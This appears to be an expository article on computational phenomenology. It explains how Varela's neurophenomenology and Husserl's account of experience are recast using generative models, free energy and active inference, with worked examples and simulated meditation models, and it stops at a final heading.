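# Computational phenomenology: Varela's neurophenomenology recast in active inference

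## Varela's programme and the idea of a generative model

Computational phenomenology uses computational models to state the structure of experience. Phenomenology is the systematic description of experience as people live it, a tradition the philosopher Edmund Husserl founded in Germany in the early twentieth century. A phenomenologist might ask how a cup can look like a solid object when only one side is in view at a time. In the 1990s the neurobiologist Francisco Varela proposed joining such descriptions to brain science, and he called this neurophenomenology. *From Generative Models to Generative Passages* (Ramstead, Seth and colleagues, 2022) restated his programme with the mathematics of generative models, which scientists in many fields use to infer hidden causes from data.

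Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model describes an experience, that a physical system such as a brain realizes the model, and that the system has the experience. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For example, someone could write an accurate model of grief on a sheet of paper, but the paper would not realize the model or feel grief.

### What Varela proposed

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a full account of what the brain does (discriminating, remembering, reporting) would still not explain why any of it comes with experience. He called this the hard problem of consciousness and looked for an "extra ingredient" to solve it. In *Neurophenomenology*, Varela (1996) agreed that experience cannot be reduced to anything else but thought it was a mistake to look for an extra ingredient. He thought science lacked a method for studying experience. Brain imaging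 was improving every year, but the people being scanned had no comparable training in describing their experience.

Varela took the method from Husserl's phenomenological reduction, which is unrelated to reducing one theory to another. It has four aspects. The subject first suspends habitual beliefs about the thing being examined and turns attention from the content of a thought or percept to the way it arises. The subject then varies the phenomenon in imagination, much as a mathematician varies a figure, to find what stays constant. Third, the subject describes these invariants in words, sketches or formulae that other people can check. The fourth aspect is training, which is needed because the attitude is fragile and casual introspection does not produce it. Varela blamed the failure of the older introspectionist psychology partly on the lack of such suspension, because experimenters told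 subjects what to look for and the reports drifted towards each laboratory's own theories.

Training may change the experience it is supposed to reveal. Hubert Dreyfus had raised a version of this objection against Varela's earlier work. Varela answered that there is no privileged, untrained experience to spoil, and that learning to observe is like learning an instrument. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that what trained subjects find holds for everyone else, which Lutz and Thompson treat as an open empirical question in *Neurophenomenology* (2003). They also claim less than Varela, who promised a "remedy for the hard problem" in his subtitle. On their reading, the programme aims to give researchers a disciplined way of relating two kinds of data, not to solve the metaphysical problem on its own terms.

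Varela's 1996 working hypothesis was that accounts of experience and their counterparts in cognitive science constrain each other. A proposed brain mechanism has to make sense of what people experience. If synchronized brain activity is supposed to integrate a conscious moment, for example, it should help explain how long a moment feels. In turn, findings about the brain can prompt a subject to look for distinctions that earlier descriptions missed. Varela applied this requirement only to brain processes at a scale relevant to experience, so an account of how a neurotransmitter diffuses does not have to fit reports of experience.

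### Mutual constraints in the laboratory

Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues applied this approach in a pilot study of four people, published in 2002. In each trial, the subject stared for seven seconds at a pattern of random dots without depth cues. The pattern then changed slightly so that each eye received a different image, and fusing the two images created the illusion of a three-dimensional shape. The subject pressed a button as soon as the shape had fully emerged, then briefly described the experience. Throughout, the experimenters used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

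The unusual part came before the recordings. Subjects practised the task many times and described each trial, while the experimenters asked open questions such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. Out of these conversations the subjects developed their own categories, which the experimenters then grouped by how ready the person had felt:

- In *steady readiness* the subject felt present and prepared, and the shape arrived with a sense of continuity.
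- In *fragmented readiness* the subject had tried to prepare, but tiredness or inner speech got in the way, and the shape came as a small surprise.
- In *unreadiness* the shape interrupted some unrelated thought. Two subjects drifted into this state and two brought it on deliberately, by fantasizing or making plans.

The experimenters sorted the trials by these reports and analysed the EEG of each group separately. Lutz and Thompson give one subject's results in detail, with 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. When the subject felt ready, activity at the frontal electrodes fell into phase synchrony (the oscillations kept a stable timing relative to one another) before the image appeared, and on average stayed synchronous through the trial. The mean reaction time was 300 milliseconds. When the subject felt unready, there was no stable synchrony before the image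 appeared, the image triggered a widespread loss of synchrony between the front and back of the head, and the mean reaction time was 600 milliseconds. In all four subjects, preparation was accompanied by a shift of energy towards the gamma band, here 30 to 70 cycles per second. The synchrony patterns differed considerably between subjects but remained stable in each subject over several days.

The reports made it possible to distinguish trials that an ordinary analysis would have averaged together, treating the variation as noise. Bockelman, Reinerman-Jones and Gallagher (2013), in *Methodological lessons in neurophenomenology*, argue against defining the same attentional states by reaction times alone, because reaction times vary for other reasons too and reports give a finer picture of the state. This seems right, though with four trained subjects the experiment can only illustrate the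 method.

The study also illustrates only half of Varela's proposal, because the descriptions shaped the analysis of the EEG but the EEG did not lead anyone to revise a description. Lutz and Thompson cite work on epilepsy as a preliminary example of influence in the other direction. Claire Petitmengin interviewed nine patients with drug-resistant seizures over eighteen months and used their descriptions to reinterpret EEG readings from before the seizures. According to Bockelman and colleagues, patients learned to notice subtle early signs and could sometimes prevent a seizure.

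### Why correspondences were not enough

A correlation between a brain pattern and a state of mind does not by itself explain the experience. Varela summarised the mistaken inference as "Φ looks like Ψ, therefore Φ explains Ψ", where Φ is a neural term and Ψ an experiential one. His example was Francis Crick's enthusiasm for single neurons linked to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the percept alternates between them. Even if the neurons' firing follows these changes, nobody has explained how the cells relate to the rest of the brain or what makes their activity an experience.

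A year later, in *The naturalization of phenomenology as the transcendence of nature*, Varela (1997) asked for more than a resemblance or even an isomorphism (a match of structure) between experience and brain process. In a passage that Ramstead and colleagues quote, he wrote that the constraints must be "operationally generative", meaning that researchers should be able to produce, in a principled way, phenomenological descriptions with explicit roots in biology. In *Toward a neurophenomenology as an account of generative passages*, Lutz (2002) used "generative" for a circulation that ties a subject's disciplined insight to an emergent biological process.

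The dot experiment pairs steady readiness with early frontal synchrony, but an experimenter cannot work out from that pairing alone what a subject would report if the synchrony rose early and then broke off just before the image appeared. A generative passage would predict the report in that case, and a trained subject could prove the prediction wrong.

Varela never fully built a generative passage. The philosopher François-David Sebbah objected that phenomenological reduction and scientific naturalization exclude each other, and that the scientific side would inevitably dominate. In *La réduction phénoménologique à l'écoute de l'expérience*, a reply published posthumously, Varela (2004) insisted that both disciplines would change in the exchange. He also conceded that "generative circulation" was so far "little more than two words", which only detailed local studies could fill in. Vörös,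 in *Neurophenomenology Revisited*, notes that Varela left suggestive fragments on naturalization but no comprehensive view. Monnier, Adel and Dumas (2025), in *Now is the time*, still describe attempts to formalize generative passages, even for one person at a time, as being at an early stage.

### Hyle, noesis and noema

The 2022 model sets out to model Husserl's account of how things come to appear to us. Suppose someone wakes in a dark room and hears rain against the window. Husserl called the raw material of this experience, a soft irregular patter, hyletic data, or hyle, from the Greek for matter. Hyle is part of the experience itself, so it does not include sound waves or nerve signals. Noesis is the act of interpreting this material, in this case hearing the patter as rain and believing that it is really raining. The noema is the thing as the person experiences it, here the rain falling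 on the whole street outside.

Constitution is the process by which a thing comes to appear in experience as the thing it is. It takes time. Each burst of patter is a partial appearance, and the noesis joins these appearances into one continuing shower. If the listener now remembers that the neighbour waters the garden at dawn, the patter may hardly change, but the listener hears a sprinkler instead of rain.

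Lutz's subjects used the same distinction when they learned to attend to their own readiness and the felt act of fusing the images (noesis) as well as to the shape (noema). Husserl would probably have resisted using any of this in brain science. As Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge, he held that constitution comes before all empirical inquiry, because brains and instruments must also first appear to someone.

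### Generative models and free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes:

p(o,s) = p(o|s) p(s)

Here o stands for the observations and s for the hidden states that may have caused them. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before any observation. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of an observation if a given state holds. The model is called generative because it can produce new data by drawing a state from the prior, then an observation from the likelihood given that state. Inference goes the other way, from an observation to the posterior, p(s|o), which is the probability of each state given that observation.

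Ramstead and colleagues illustrate the prior with the probability of rain in Montreal, which they set at 20%. If a patter at the window has probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it does not, the total probability of the patter is p(o) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. This is the model evidence, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the observation. The posterior probability of rain is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

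With two states this is easy arithmetic. A realistic model has so many combinations of states that the sum for p(o) becomes impractical. Approximate inference therefore works with a simpler distribution, q(s), as a stand-in for the posterior, and adjusts q to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as it can:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s)||p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

E_q means the average over states, weighted by q, and ln is the natural logarithm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The second expression follows from the first because p(o,s) = p(s|o) p(o) and ln p(o) does not depend on s, so it can be taken outside the average. Since KL is never negative, F is never less than −ln p(o). The first expression gives F without requiring p(o).

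In the rain example, −ln p(o) is about 1.35. If q stays at the prior, with a 20% belief in rain, F is about 1.86. Moving q to 69% lowers F to 1.35, the minimum for any q. Researchers also compare whole models by their free energy, taking the lowest F as a sign of the most evidence. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that q is a good approximation, since a large F can result from a poor q as well as a poor model.

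The sign of F causes confusion in the literature. Machine-learning texts often maximize the "evidence lower bound", which equals −F and never exceeds ln p(o). Ramstead and colleagues equate free energy with this bound in one passage and with its negative in another. The second is correct for F as defined above.

Three more terms come from the free energy principle, the claim that systems that persist can be described as if they minimized variational free energy. How much this claim explains is disputed, but the terms can be used without settling that. Active inference is an account of perception and action in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it expects and to learn from them. The listener who gets up to look out of the window, for example, is sampling new data about the rain. Precision is the confidence given to a signal or belief, formally an inverse variance or a similar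 weight. Patter heard through thick double glazing has low precision, so it should shift the belief in rain only slightly. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that forms the statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. Once the values of these variables are known, the states inside give no further information about the outside.

### Three meanings of "generative"

Monnier and colleagues distinguish three senses of "generative", two of which appear in the title of the 2022 paper. The third, which phenomenologists already used, is that of *generative phenomenology*, which comes from Husserl's late work and concerns how meaning arises between people and passes down through history and culture. For example, a farmer who hears the rain as the end of a drought has learned to hear it that way from others. Varela had this sense in mind when he spoke of a "generative neurophenomenology"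 that would include social life.

A *generative passage* is the two-way link between experience and biology that Varela asked for in 1997. Monnier and colleagues require it to be formally precise enough for mathematical and scientific treatment, grounded in situated, embodied processes, and in contact with lived experience. They use *generative model* to mean a formal system that can produce new data from learned probabilistic patterns or rules. They add that such a model is not an artificial consciousness, and that researchers can use one without believing that experience is computation.

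A generative model is not automatically a generative passage either. The rain model above is precise, but nothing connects its numbers to a listener's body or to anything a particular listener reported, so it meets only the first of the three conditions.

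## How the 2022 paper models experience as inference

Ramstead and colleagues turn the rain example into a model of experience by keeping the mathematics of an ordinary generative model and changing what the variables stand for. The observations, ordinarily sensory signals, become hyletic data (the patter as the listener feels it). The hidden state, ordinarily the weather outside, becomes the noema (the rain as the listener hears it). They propose that constitution works like an inference from an observation to its cause.

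### The parts of the model

The central figure of the paper sets a generic model of perception beside a simple model for phenomenology, with these parts:

- The *observations* are the hyletic data. The authors compare them to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and describe them as fully accessible to the person who has them.
- The *prior* holds phenomenological knowledge about what the person's world contains and what usually gives rise to which sensations.
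- The *likelihood* is the probability of each kind of hyle if a given thing were there to be experienced.
- The *hidden state* is the noema, the "phenomenological hypothesis" that makes the best sense of the hyle.
- The *true cause* appears in the figure only for contrast. A follower of Kant would put the noumenon here, the thing as it is apart from anyone's experience of it.

The 2022 paper represents noesis through the model and its inversion, with no separate component for it. It identifies the attitude a listener brings to a sound with the prior and likelihood together, and the act of "animating" the hyle with inverting the model, which means computing the posterior. Noesis therefore covers both a standing set of expectations and their use on a particular occasion.

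The prior is also ambiguous. In the figure it stands for the claims of philosophers such as Husserl and Merleau-Ponty about the structure of experience, but elsewhere in the paper it stands for what the person implicitly knows. The two differ, since someone who has never heard of Husserl still has expectations about melodies. The paper does not separate them, though it would be natural to put the philosophers' claims into the model's structure and the listener's expectations into its parameter values.

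### Causes within experience

In Ramstead and colleagues' model, the inferred causes are the things as experienced, not objects hidden behind the appearances. Most models of perception reconstruct something outside the perceiver, such as the object that reflected light into the eye, but Ramstead and colleagues reject that reading of their own model.

In a generative model, a "cause" is only a variable on which the probability of the observations depends. It need not come first in time or exert any force, so the noema can cause the hyle and also result from interpreting it without circularity. Phenomenologists generally avoid causal language for relations within experience and speak instead of motivation, in which one phenomenon leads to another through its meaning. Bogotá and Djebbara (2023) suggest in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* that the conditional dependencies in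 such models could connect motivation with causation, but they don't develop the idea.

The change also affects what counts as an error. Someone can check an ordinary inference about rain by looking out of the window. But this model is supposed to infer what a person experiences, so if the person hallucinates a red mug, the mug is still the correct noema. Husserl thought the person could be wrong that the mug is real but not that they are seeing red. The model fails when it infers a different noema from the one the person had, and only the person's description can reveal that. It therefore depends on the careful first-person reports that Varela wanted.

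Ramstead and colleagues also suggest stacking such models, so that a stable noema at one level can serve as hyle for the next. For example, the experienced parts of a body can become the material for experiencing a whole person.

### Three notes of a melody

The paper's worked example, taken from Husserl, is hearing sounds as a melody. The sounds first arise as sensations, the listener takes them to be something real, and over time a melody appears. The paper contains no simulation or data, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

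Suppose the listener considers two hypotheses, "melody" with a prior of 0.2 and "unrelated tones" with a prior of 0.8. Three notes follow. Each has probability 0.8 if there is a melody and 0.4 if the tones are unrelated, and the notes are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Then:

p(notes|melody) = 0.8³ = 0.512

p(notes|unrelated) = 0.4³ = 0.064

p(notes) = 0.2 × 0.512 + 0.8 × 0.064 = 0.1536

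p(melody|notes) = 0.1024 / 0.1536 = 2/3

Belief in the melody rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after the first note, 1/2 after the second and 2/3 after the third.

In terms of free energy, the same change is a trade-off. Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, write free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the current belief from the prior, and accuracy is the average log probability of the observations under that belief. If the listener keeps the prior, complexity is zero and accuracy is −2.33, so free energy is 2.33 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Moving to the posterior raises complexity to 0.51 but improves accuracy by 0.97, to −1.36, so free energy falls to its minimum of 1.87 nats.

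The calculation leaves out two features of experience. First, a listener hears a whole melody, even though the model gives it a probability of only 2/3. Ramstead and colleagues describe the noema as the interpretation with the most evidence, which suggests that it is the likelier hypothesis. The 2/3 might then express the listener's attitude, a somewhat hesitant belief, but the paper does not settle this. Second, the calculation ignores order, so the same three notes played backwards would give the same posterior. Ramstead and colleagues attribute the binding of notes into a melody to the model's temporal depth, meaning its beliefs about how causes unfold. Such a model needs hidden states for successive positions in the tune and probabilities for moving between them.

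### What the authors commit to

Naturalizing phenomenology can mean three things. Ramstead and colleagues accept only methodological naturalism, which uses methods from the natural sciences to study experience. They take no position on ontological naturalism, which would restate everything phenomenology describes in terms of scientifically recognized entities, or on epistemological naturalism, which would ground phenomenological knowledge in explanations of the causal relations between physical things.

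The authors allow two readings of their models. A model may be a tool with which a scientist describes constitution from outside, or it may describe inferences that the mind really performs. Their approach is compatible with the second, stronger reading but does not require it. Without further assumptions, the models are not models of the brain, though the authors hope they will limit which brain mechanisms could realize a given experience. The authors also ask whether a model could have experiences of its own, but do not answer.

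The 2022 paper places this first step mostly within formal phenomenology, which looks for mathematical structures that match the structures of experience. Varela had said in 1997 that such a match was not enough, so the 2022 model is one half of a possible generative passage.

### The mapping onto active inference

A stream of experience requires states that change and a person who acts. Active inference models in discrete time usually store the relevant probabilities in arrays labelled A to E. Albarracin and colleagues match these to Husserl's terms, developing a mapping that some of them had first proposed in 2022:

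| Part of the model | What it holds | Counterpart in Husserl |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (o) | Sensory information | Hyletic data |
| Hidden states (s) | Causes of the observations | Things as perceived |
| Likelihood (A) | Probability of each observation in each state | Sedimented knowledge, the background understanding that past experience leaves behind |
| Transitions (B) | Probability of each next state, given the present state and action | Sedimented knowledge |
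| Preferences (C) | Observations the agent prefers | Fulfilment or frustration of what one anticipated |
| Initial beliefs (D) | Probability of each state at the start | Beliefs shaped by earlier experience |
| Habits (E) | Actions the agent tends to take | Horizon, the further possibilities that an experience implies |
| Policies (π) | Possible sequences of actions | Possible courses of action |

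Suppose the listener hears the three notes through a wall and can stay put or press an ear against it. The model scores each policy by its expected free energy, the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the anticipated observations diverge from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how poorly the observations would reveal their causes. Pressing an ear to the wall reduces ambiguity, so the agent favours it if the risks are equal. The mapping thus gives the body a role in constitution, which the simpler 2022 model did not spell out.

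Some of the matches are looser than the table suggests. Ramstead and colleagues call hyle fully accessible, while Albarracin and colleagues say people do not perceive it directly. Both can be true if a person lives through sensations without perceiving them as objects, which is close to Husserl's view. The match for preferences is harder to defend. For Husserl, an anticipation is fulfilled when the expected thing arrives, whether or not anyone wanted it. A dental patient expects the drill and gets it, but does not prefer it. Active inference blurs this difference because it writes preferences as prior probabilities of observations. Comparing a forecast from A and B with what arrives would be closer to Husserl's idea.

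### Husserl's objections and Depraz's remark

Husserl developed phenomenology in opposition to the idea that an empirical science could explain consciousness or knowledge. He argued that every science relies on standards of truth and evidence, so deriving those standards from a science would be circular. He also thought that some truths about experience hold necessarily. Any sound a person hears must have a pitch, a timbre and an intensity, and no experiment could overturn this. He doubted, too, that mathematics could capture the fluid forms in which things appear.

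Defenders of naturalization often reply to the last point that Husserl lacked the right mathematics, such as dynamical systems theory. That may be true, but it does not answer the other two arguments. Ramstead and colleagues can answer the circularity argument by pointing out that their model uses standards of evidence without claiming to justify them. Necessary truths are harder to accommodate, because Husserl's claim about sound is not open to revision in the way a prior of 0.2 is. A modeller could build the claim into the model's structure, so that every state representing a sound also represents a pitch, but the inference would then presuppose the claim rather than explain why it is true.

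The paper reports a related point from the phenomenologist Natalie Depraz, who told the authors that constitution in Husserl's sense is fundamentally "orthogonal" to inference as an explicit procedure in science and philosophy. A person who hears a melody does not weigh evidence and conclude that one is playing. The authors reply that they are not equating constitution with inference. The question "which interpretation has the most evidence?" stands for a set of relationships, and nobody has to ask it. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since equations can describe a falling stone without the stone solving them.

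The calculation above does not answer a deeper part of the objection. Husserl meant constitution to cover both how a listener moves between "melody" and "unrelated tones" and how melodies came to be among the things that could appear at all. The calculation described only the first, because it started with both possibilities already given.

### Zahavi's neo-Kantian charge

In *Brain, mind, world*, the philosopher Dan Zahavi (2018) criticizes the view that the content of experience is a simulation generated by the brain. Some supporters of predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and passes on the errors, draw this conclusion from it. Zahavi finds a remarkably similar view among nineteenth-century German neo-Kantians, some of whom came to doubt that it was coherent. One difficulty is that if the brain constructs everything a person experiences, the brain a neuroscientist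 observes is a construct too. According to Zahavi, Husserl's idealism was partly a reaction against this kind of representationalism and an attempt to protect the objectivity of the experienced world.

Predictive theories resemble Kant's philosophy. Swanson (2016), in *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, argues that Kant anticipated several of their core ideas, including that percepts are generated top-down and that imagination plays a role in perception. But Piekarski (2017), in a commentary titled *Brain, Mind, World*, argues that some versions of predictive processing do not continue neo-Kantianism.

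Zahavi's charge predates the 2022 paper and mostly doesn't apply to it if the paper's model is only a tool. The model contains no noumenon and no brain producing a simulation, and its causes are the experienced things themselves. But the charge does apply if the mind or brain really performs these inferences. The hyle then becomes an input and the noema an internal construct, and it is no longer clear how the person experiences the rain itself rather than a hypothesis about rain.

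### The experience of time

Husserl thought that the experience of time underlies all other constitution. Someone listening to the third note of a melody still hears the second as just past, which Husserl called retention, and implicitly anticipates a fourth, which he called protention. He called the awareness of the note sounding now the primal impression. If the melody breaks off, the listener is surprised, which shows that they were anticipating another note.

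Bogotá and Djebbara ask how a model that moves in discrete steps could describe this continuous flow. They set two criteria. An experienced present must include the just-past and the about-to-occur, and it must bring together subjective time and the objective order of events. They conclude that active inference meets both, so their paper is a defence of the framework against the problem it raises. Their argument relies on the rule for updating a belief about the state at time τ, which without actions is:

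s_τ = σ(ln B_{τ−1}s_{τ−1} + ln B_τ · s_{τ+1} + ln A · o_τ)

The first term carries information forward from the previous state, the second carries it back from the next state, and the third comes from the current observation. The softmax function, σ, turns the result into probabilities that sum to one.

The backward term uses later notes as evidence about earlier ones. Suppose the sounds can now switch between "melody" and "unrelated tones" with a probability of 0.1 from one note to the next. After the first note, the probability that it belongs to a melody is 1/3. Once all three notes have sounded, exact inference gives a probability of 0.56 for the first note. This fits Husserl's idea that what comes next can alter what a person retains.

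Bogotá and Djebbara label the forward term protention, the backward term primal impression and the observation term retention, which they do by assigning the current observation to the previous moment. Albarracin and colleagues instead treat new data as the primal impression. They place the contents of retention and protention mainly in the model's parameters, as implicit knowledge, and not in its moment-to-moment estimates. If two groups can give the same part of an equation different Husserlian names, and neither offers a test to decide between them, the fit is weak evidence for either reading. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes step by step, with each state depending only on the one before. Bogotá and Djebbara grant that their analysis applies to any such model with a similar update, so it could also apply to a program that infers the weather from umbrella sales.

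Bogotá's *Can the predictive mind represent time?* (2023) is more critical of related theories in which the brain separately estimates what has just happened, what is happening and what comes next. Husserl had objected to his teacher Franz Brentano's view that imagination supplies the notes just past, because perceiving a melody would then be no different from imagining one. Bogotá argues that the predictive theories return to Brentano's position, and that a series of separate representations does not explain how a note continuously fades into the past.

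He limits this criticism to theories that take the brain to contain representations, and sets active inference aside. The point about discreteness still seems relevant to the mapping by Albarracin and colleagues, since its states come in separate steps. A modeller could avoid the steps by writing the generative model as equations of motion in continuous time, an option Ramstead and colleagues mention, but continuity in the equations might not explain continuity in experience.

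Evidence for predictive coding is not automatically evidence for protention. Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, describes the theory's "prediction" neurons as tuned to cancel sensory input, and cancelling a note that is sounding now is not the same as anticipating the next one.

### Predictions or new labels

So far the mapping is mostly relabeling. Bogotá and Djebbara do predict that serial dependence, the tendency of recent stimuli to bias current perception, will occur in the other senses, since they say researchers had tested it only in vision. But many models that carry information from one moment to the next would predict the same thing. Albarracin and colleagues, who extend the mapping to goals shared by a group, acknowledge that their proposal "does not provide a specific testable model yet". In the published reviews of *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent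 Active Inference*, one reviewer found "no empirical investigation or evidence whatsoever", and the authors largely agreed.

An experimenter could test the melody example by varying how often melodies occur, estimating the probabilities from some of the trials, and predicting when a listener will first report a melody in the rest. With a prior of 0.5, belief reaches 2/3 after one note instead of three. Accurate predictions would support a Bayesian account of hearing, but that account would not require Husserl's vocabulary. The vocabulary would be useful if it led to predictions about the experience itself. A model with the backward term implies that the first note should seem different in retrospect, while a model that only carries information forward leaves its probability at 1/3. Trained listeners might be able to report the difference.

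Bellingrath (2024), in *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension*, comes closer to this with an active inference model of how long the present moment feels. In simulations, the model produces two distortions of time perception, including intentional binding, in which the interval between a voluntary action and its effect seems shorter than it is. Psychologists already knew of this effect, so reproducing it is weaker evidence than predicting something new. Still, the result depends on how the model works, and renaming its variables would not have produced it.

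## Linking models of experience to the brain

The 2022 model describes how a melody takes shape for a listener but leaves out the listener's brain. Much of the later work that tries to link such models to the brain is about meditation, because practised meditators can describe lapses of attention that other people might not notice.

### A model of losing and regaining focus

A meditator trying to follow the breath starts planning dinner, eventually notices, and returns to the breath. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021) simulated this cycle with a three-level generative model. The lowest level infers what the agent is perceiving, the middle level infers whether the agent is focused or distracted, and the top level represents how aware the agent is of its own attention.

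Each level of the model sets the precision of the level below. Focus raises the precision of perceptual evidence, and awareness raises the precision of evidence about attention. Such a model has parametric depth, meaning it includes beliefs about the parameters of its own inference as well as about the world.

Precision here works as an exponent. Suppose a sensation has a probability of 0.75 if the meditator is breathing in and 0.25 if not. The model raises both numbers to the power of the precision and rescales them so that they sum to one. They become 0.90 and 0.10 for a focused agent with a precision of 2, and 0.63 and 0.37 for a distracted agent with a precision of 0.5. If both agents start undecided, the distracted one needs four such sensations in a row to become as sure as the focused one is after one.

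The same calculation applies one level up, where the evidence is about the agent's own attention. An agent with low awareness needs more evidence before it concludes that its mind has wandered, so its mind wanders for longer. In the model, redirecting attention is an action that the agent selects much as it would select a movement.

In the simulation, the agent alternated between focus and mind-wandering during a task that required sustained attention. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a review of predictive-processing models, describes the result as a proof of concept. The result shows that three levels linked by precision can produce this cycle. The simulation had no human participants, so it provides no evidence that people's minds wander for this reason.

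### One path, two geometries

The 2021 model does not identify its precisions with anything in the brain. In *Deep computational neurophenomenology* (2025), Sandved-Smith and co-workers propose a connection based on information geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions. "Deep" refers to parametric depth. Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation* that parametrically deep models cover how a person experiences something as well as what the person experiences.

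The argument starts from a Markov blanket between a system and its surroundings. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) pairs each blanket state with the most probable external state. If each blanket state also has a typical internal state, a researcher can treat that internal state as encoding a belief about the outside. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) defines two geometries for the internal states. The intrinsic geometry measures the distance between probability distributions over the internal states themselves, and the extrinsic geometry measures the distance between the beliefs those states encode.

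For example, suppose a group of neurons encodes the probability of rain in its firing rate, with 20 spikes per second for 20% and 69 for 69%. If the rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 7, the two rates are 49/7 = 7 units apart in the intrinsic geometry. Doubling the noise halves that distance to 3.5. The extrinsic distance between the two beliefs stays at about 1.0 because the beliefs have not changed.

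A recording of the firing rate climbing from 20 to 69 would therefore also trace a growing conviction that it is raining, and a listener's report of that conviction would be evidence about the firing rate. This is the proposed generative passage, which the 2025 paper claims only "under certain conditions". It requires at least that the internal states encode beliefs and that experience depends on those beliefs. Going from a report back to the brain also requires some way to choose between brain states that encode the same belief. If two groups of neurons could both encode a 69% chance of rain, the report would not reveal which one had been active.

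Sandved-Smith and co-workers call their method meta-Bayesian. The scientist models participants who are making inferences about their own minds, so a trained participant's insight becomes data. The method keeps Varela's emphasis on training and uses participants' reports to constrain parameters such as the precision of attention.

### The Rosetta Stone hypothesis

Da Costa, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology*, turn the second assumption into predictions. They suppose that the content of experience is a function of the beliefs that the brain encodes:

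p = φ(q_μ)

Here p is the content of experience (in earlier formulas it was a probability), q_μ is the belief encoded by the internal states μ, and φ is an unknown mapping. In the strongest version, φ is the identity and every encoded belief is part of experience. In weaker versions, experience includes only some of the beliefs, or a coarser summary of them. In the weakest version, φ could be any function.

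The Fisher distance measures the difference between two beliefs as the length of the shortest path between them in the extrinsic geometry. Suppose one person believes the temperature is −2°C and another believes it is 2°C, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Their beliefs are 3.24 nats apart. If both are less sure, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the distance falls to 0.98 nats, although their best guesses still differ by 4 degrees.

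A change of confidence alone also moves a belief. When two bell-shaped beliefs have the same mean, the formula reduces to

d = √2 ln(σ₂/σ₁)

where σ₁ is the smaller standard deviation and σ₂ the larger. Someone who goes on believing that it is −2°C, but whose standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 degrees, has moved 1.96 nats. That is twice the distance between the two unsure people. If experience follows belief in this way, becoming unsure of something can change experience more than changing one's mind about it.

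Da Costa and colleagues derive several predictions:

- *Similarity.* Two stimuli should seem more different when a person attends to them or feels confident about what they are.
- *Effort.* A task should feel harder the further experience travels during it. Existing accounts compare only the beliefs at the start and the end. Someone who becomes convinced that the stove is on, then remembers switching it off, may end with the original belief. The comparison gives zero effort, but the path has some length.
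- *Energy.* Over a fixed period, longer paths through belief space should go with higher energy use in the brain.
- *Duration.* Periods of high attention or confidence should feel longer, because precise beliefs travel further when they change.

How much these tests could reveal depends on φ. The similarity prediction holds if φ is the identity or picks out beliefs whose precision varies with attention, but an arbitrary φ yields no general prediction. A researcher who found no effect could therefore reject a particular φ and keep the central assumption. The energy prediction holds for every φ, so confirming it would support a link between beliefs and the brain but reveal little about experience. The effort test seems more useful because it compares path length with a rival measure in the same task.

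### Simulated meditators

In 2026 two groups published more elaborate models of meditation. Kavi, Friedman and Patow (2026), in *Thoughtseeds as Latent Causes*, simulate a meditator who passes through four phases: focusing on the breath, mind-wandering, becoming aware of the lapse, and redirecting attention. Their model has three layers:

- The bottom layer generates activity in seven large-scale brain networks, including the default mode network, which is often active during mind-wandering.
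- The middle layer infers from this activity which phase the meditator is in and how active each of five "thoughtseeds" is. These are the sensation of the breath, an intention to return to it, two distractions and a cue that helps the meditator recognize a lapse.
- The top layer has a workspace that holds at most one thought or sensation at a time, which stands for what the meditator is experiencing. It also monitors whether attention has lapsed.

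The model separates being distracted from knowing it. It counts a lapse as recognized if a distraction has held the workspace during the lapse, monitoring is above its resting level, and the estimated probability that focus has gone is at least one half. Kavi and colleagues adapted this estimate from the 2021 model. The clarity of monitoring multiplies the evidence in log odds, which is equivalent to raising a likelihood to a power. Recognizing the lapse does not remove the distraction from the workspace, so the simulated meditator can keep planning dinner after realizing that it is doing so.

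The study used no human data. It compared a simulated expert with a simulated novice in five pairs of runs. In each run the model trained for the equivalent of 40 minutes, and the analysis covered just under seven minutes of later activity. After recognizing a lapse, the expert typically began redirecting attention in 1.8 seconds and the novice in 2.8, and the expert was faster in all five pairs. The expert's median return to the breath was also faster (1.5 seconds against 2.4), but the expert was not faster in every pair. When recognition began during a distraction, it typically overlapped with the distraction for 0.6 seconds in both meditators.

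Kavi and colleagues built in some of the similarities to real meditators. They set the simulated expert to focus for longer, wander for less time and have lower default-mode activity, in line with earlier studies. They also gave the middle layer a starting description of what each phase looks like in the brain networks, and in the run they illustrate, it identified the phase correctly at least 99.9% of the time. They did not set the expert's clearer monitoring during breath focus in advance, but it followed from these settings. They do not treat the recognition events as independent evidence that the model explains conscious recognition, since they wrote the rule to produce such events. The 0.6-second overlap is more interesting, but nobody has a validated way to measure it in people.

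In *Awareness of being*, Idei, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026) trained a simulated neural-network agent to predict its bodily state and surroundings. They found that changing one parameter could keep the agent's attention on its present bodily state, an effect they compare to mindfulness.

### From resemblance to fit

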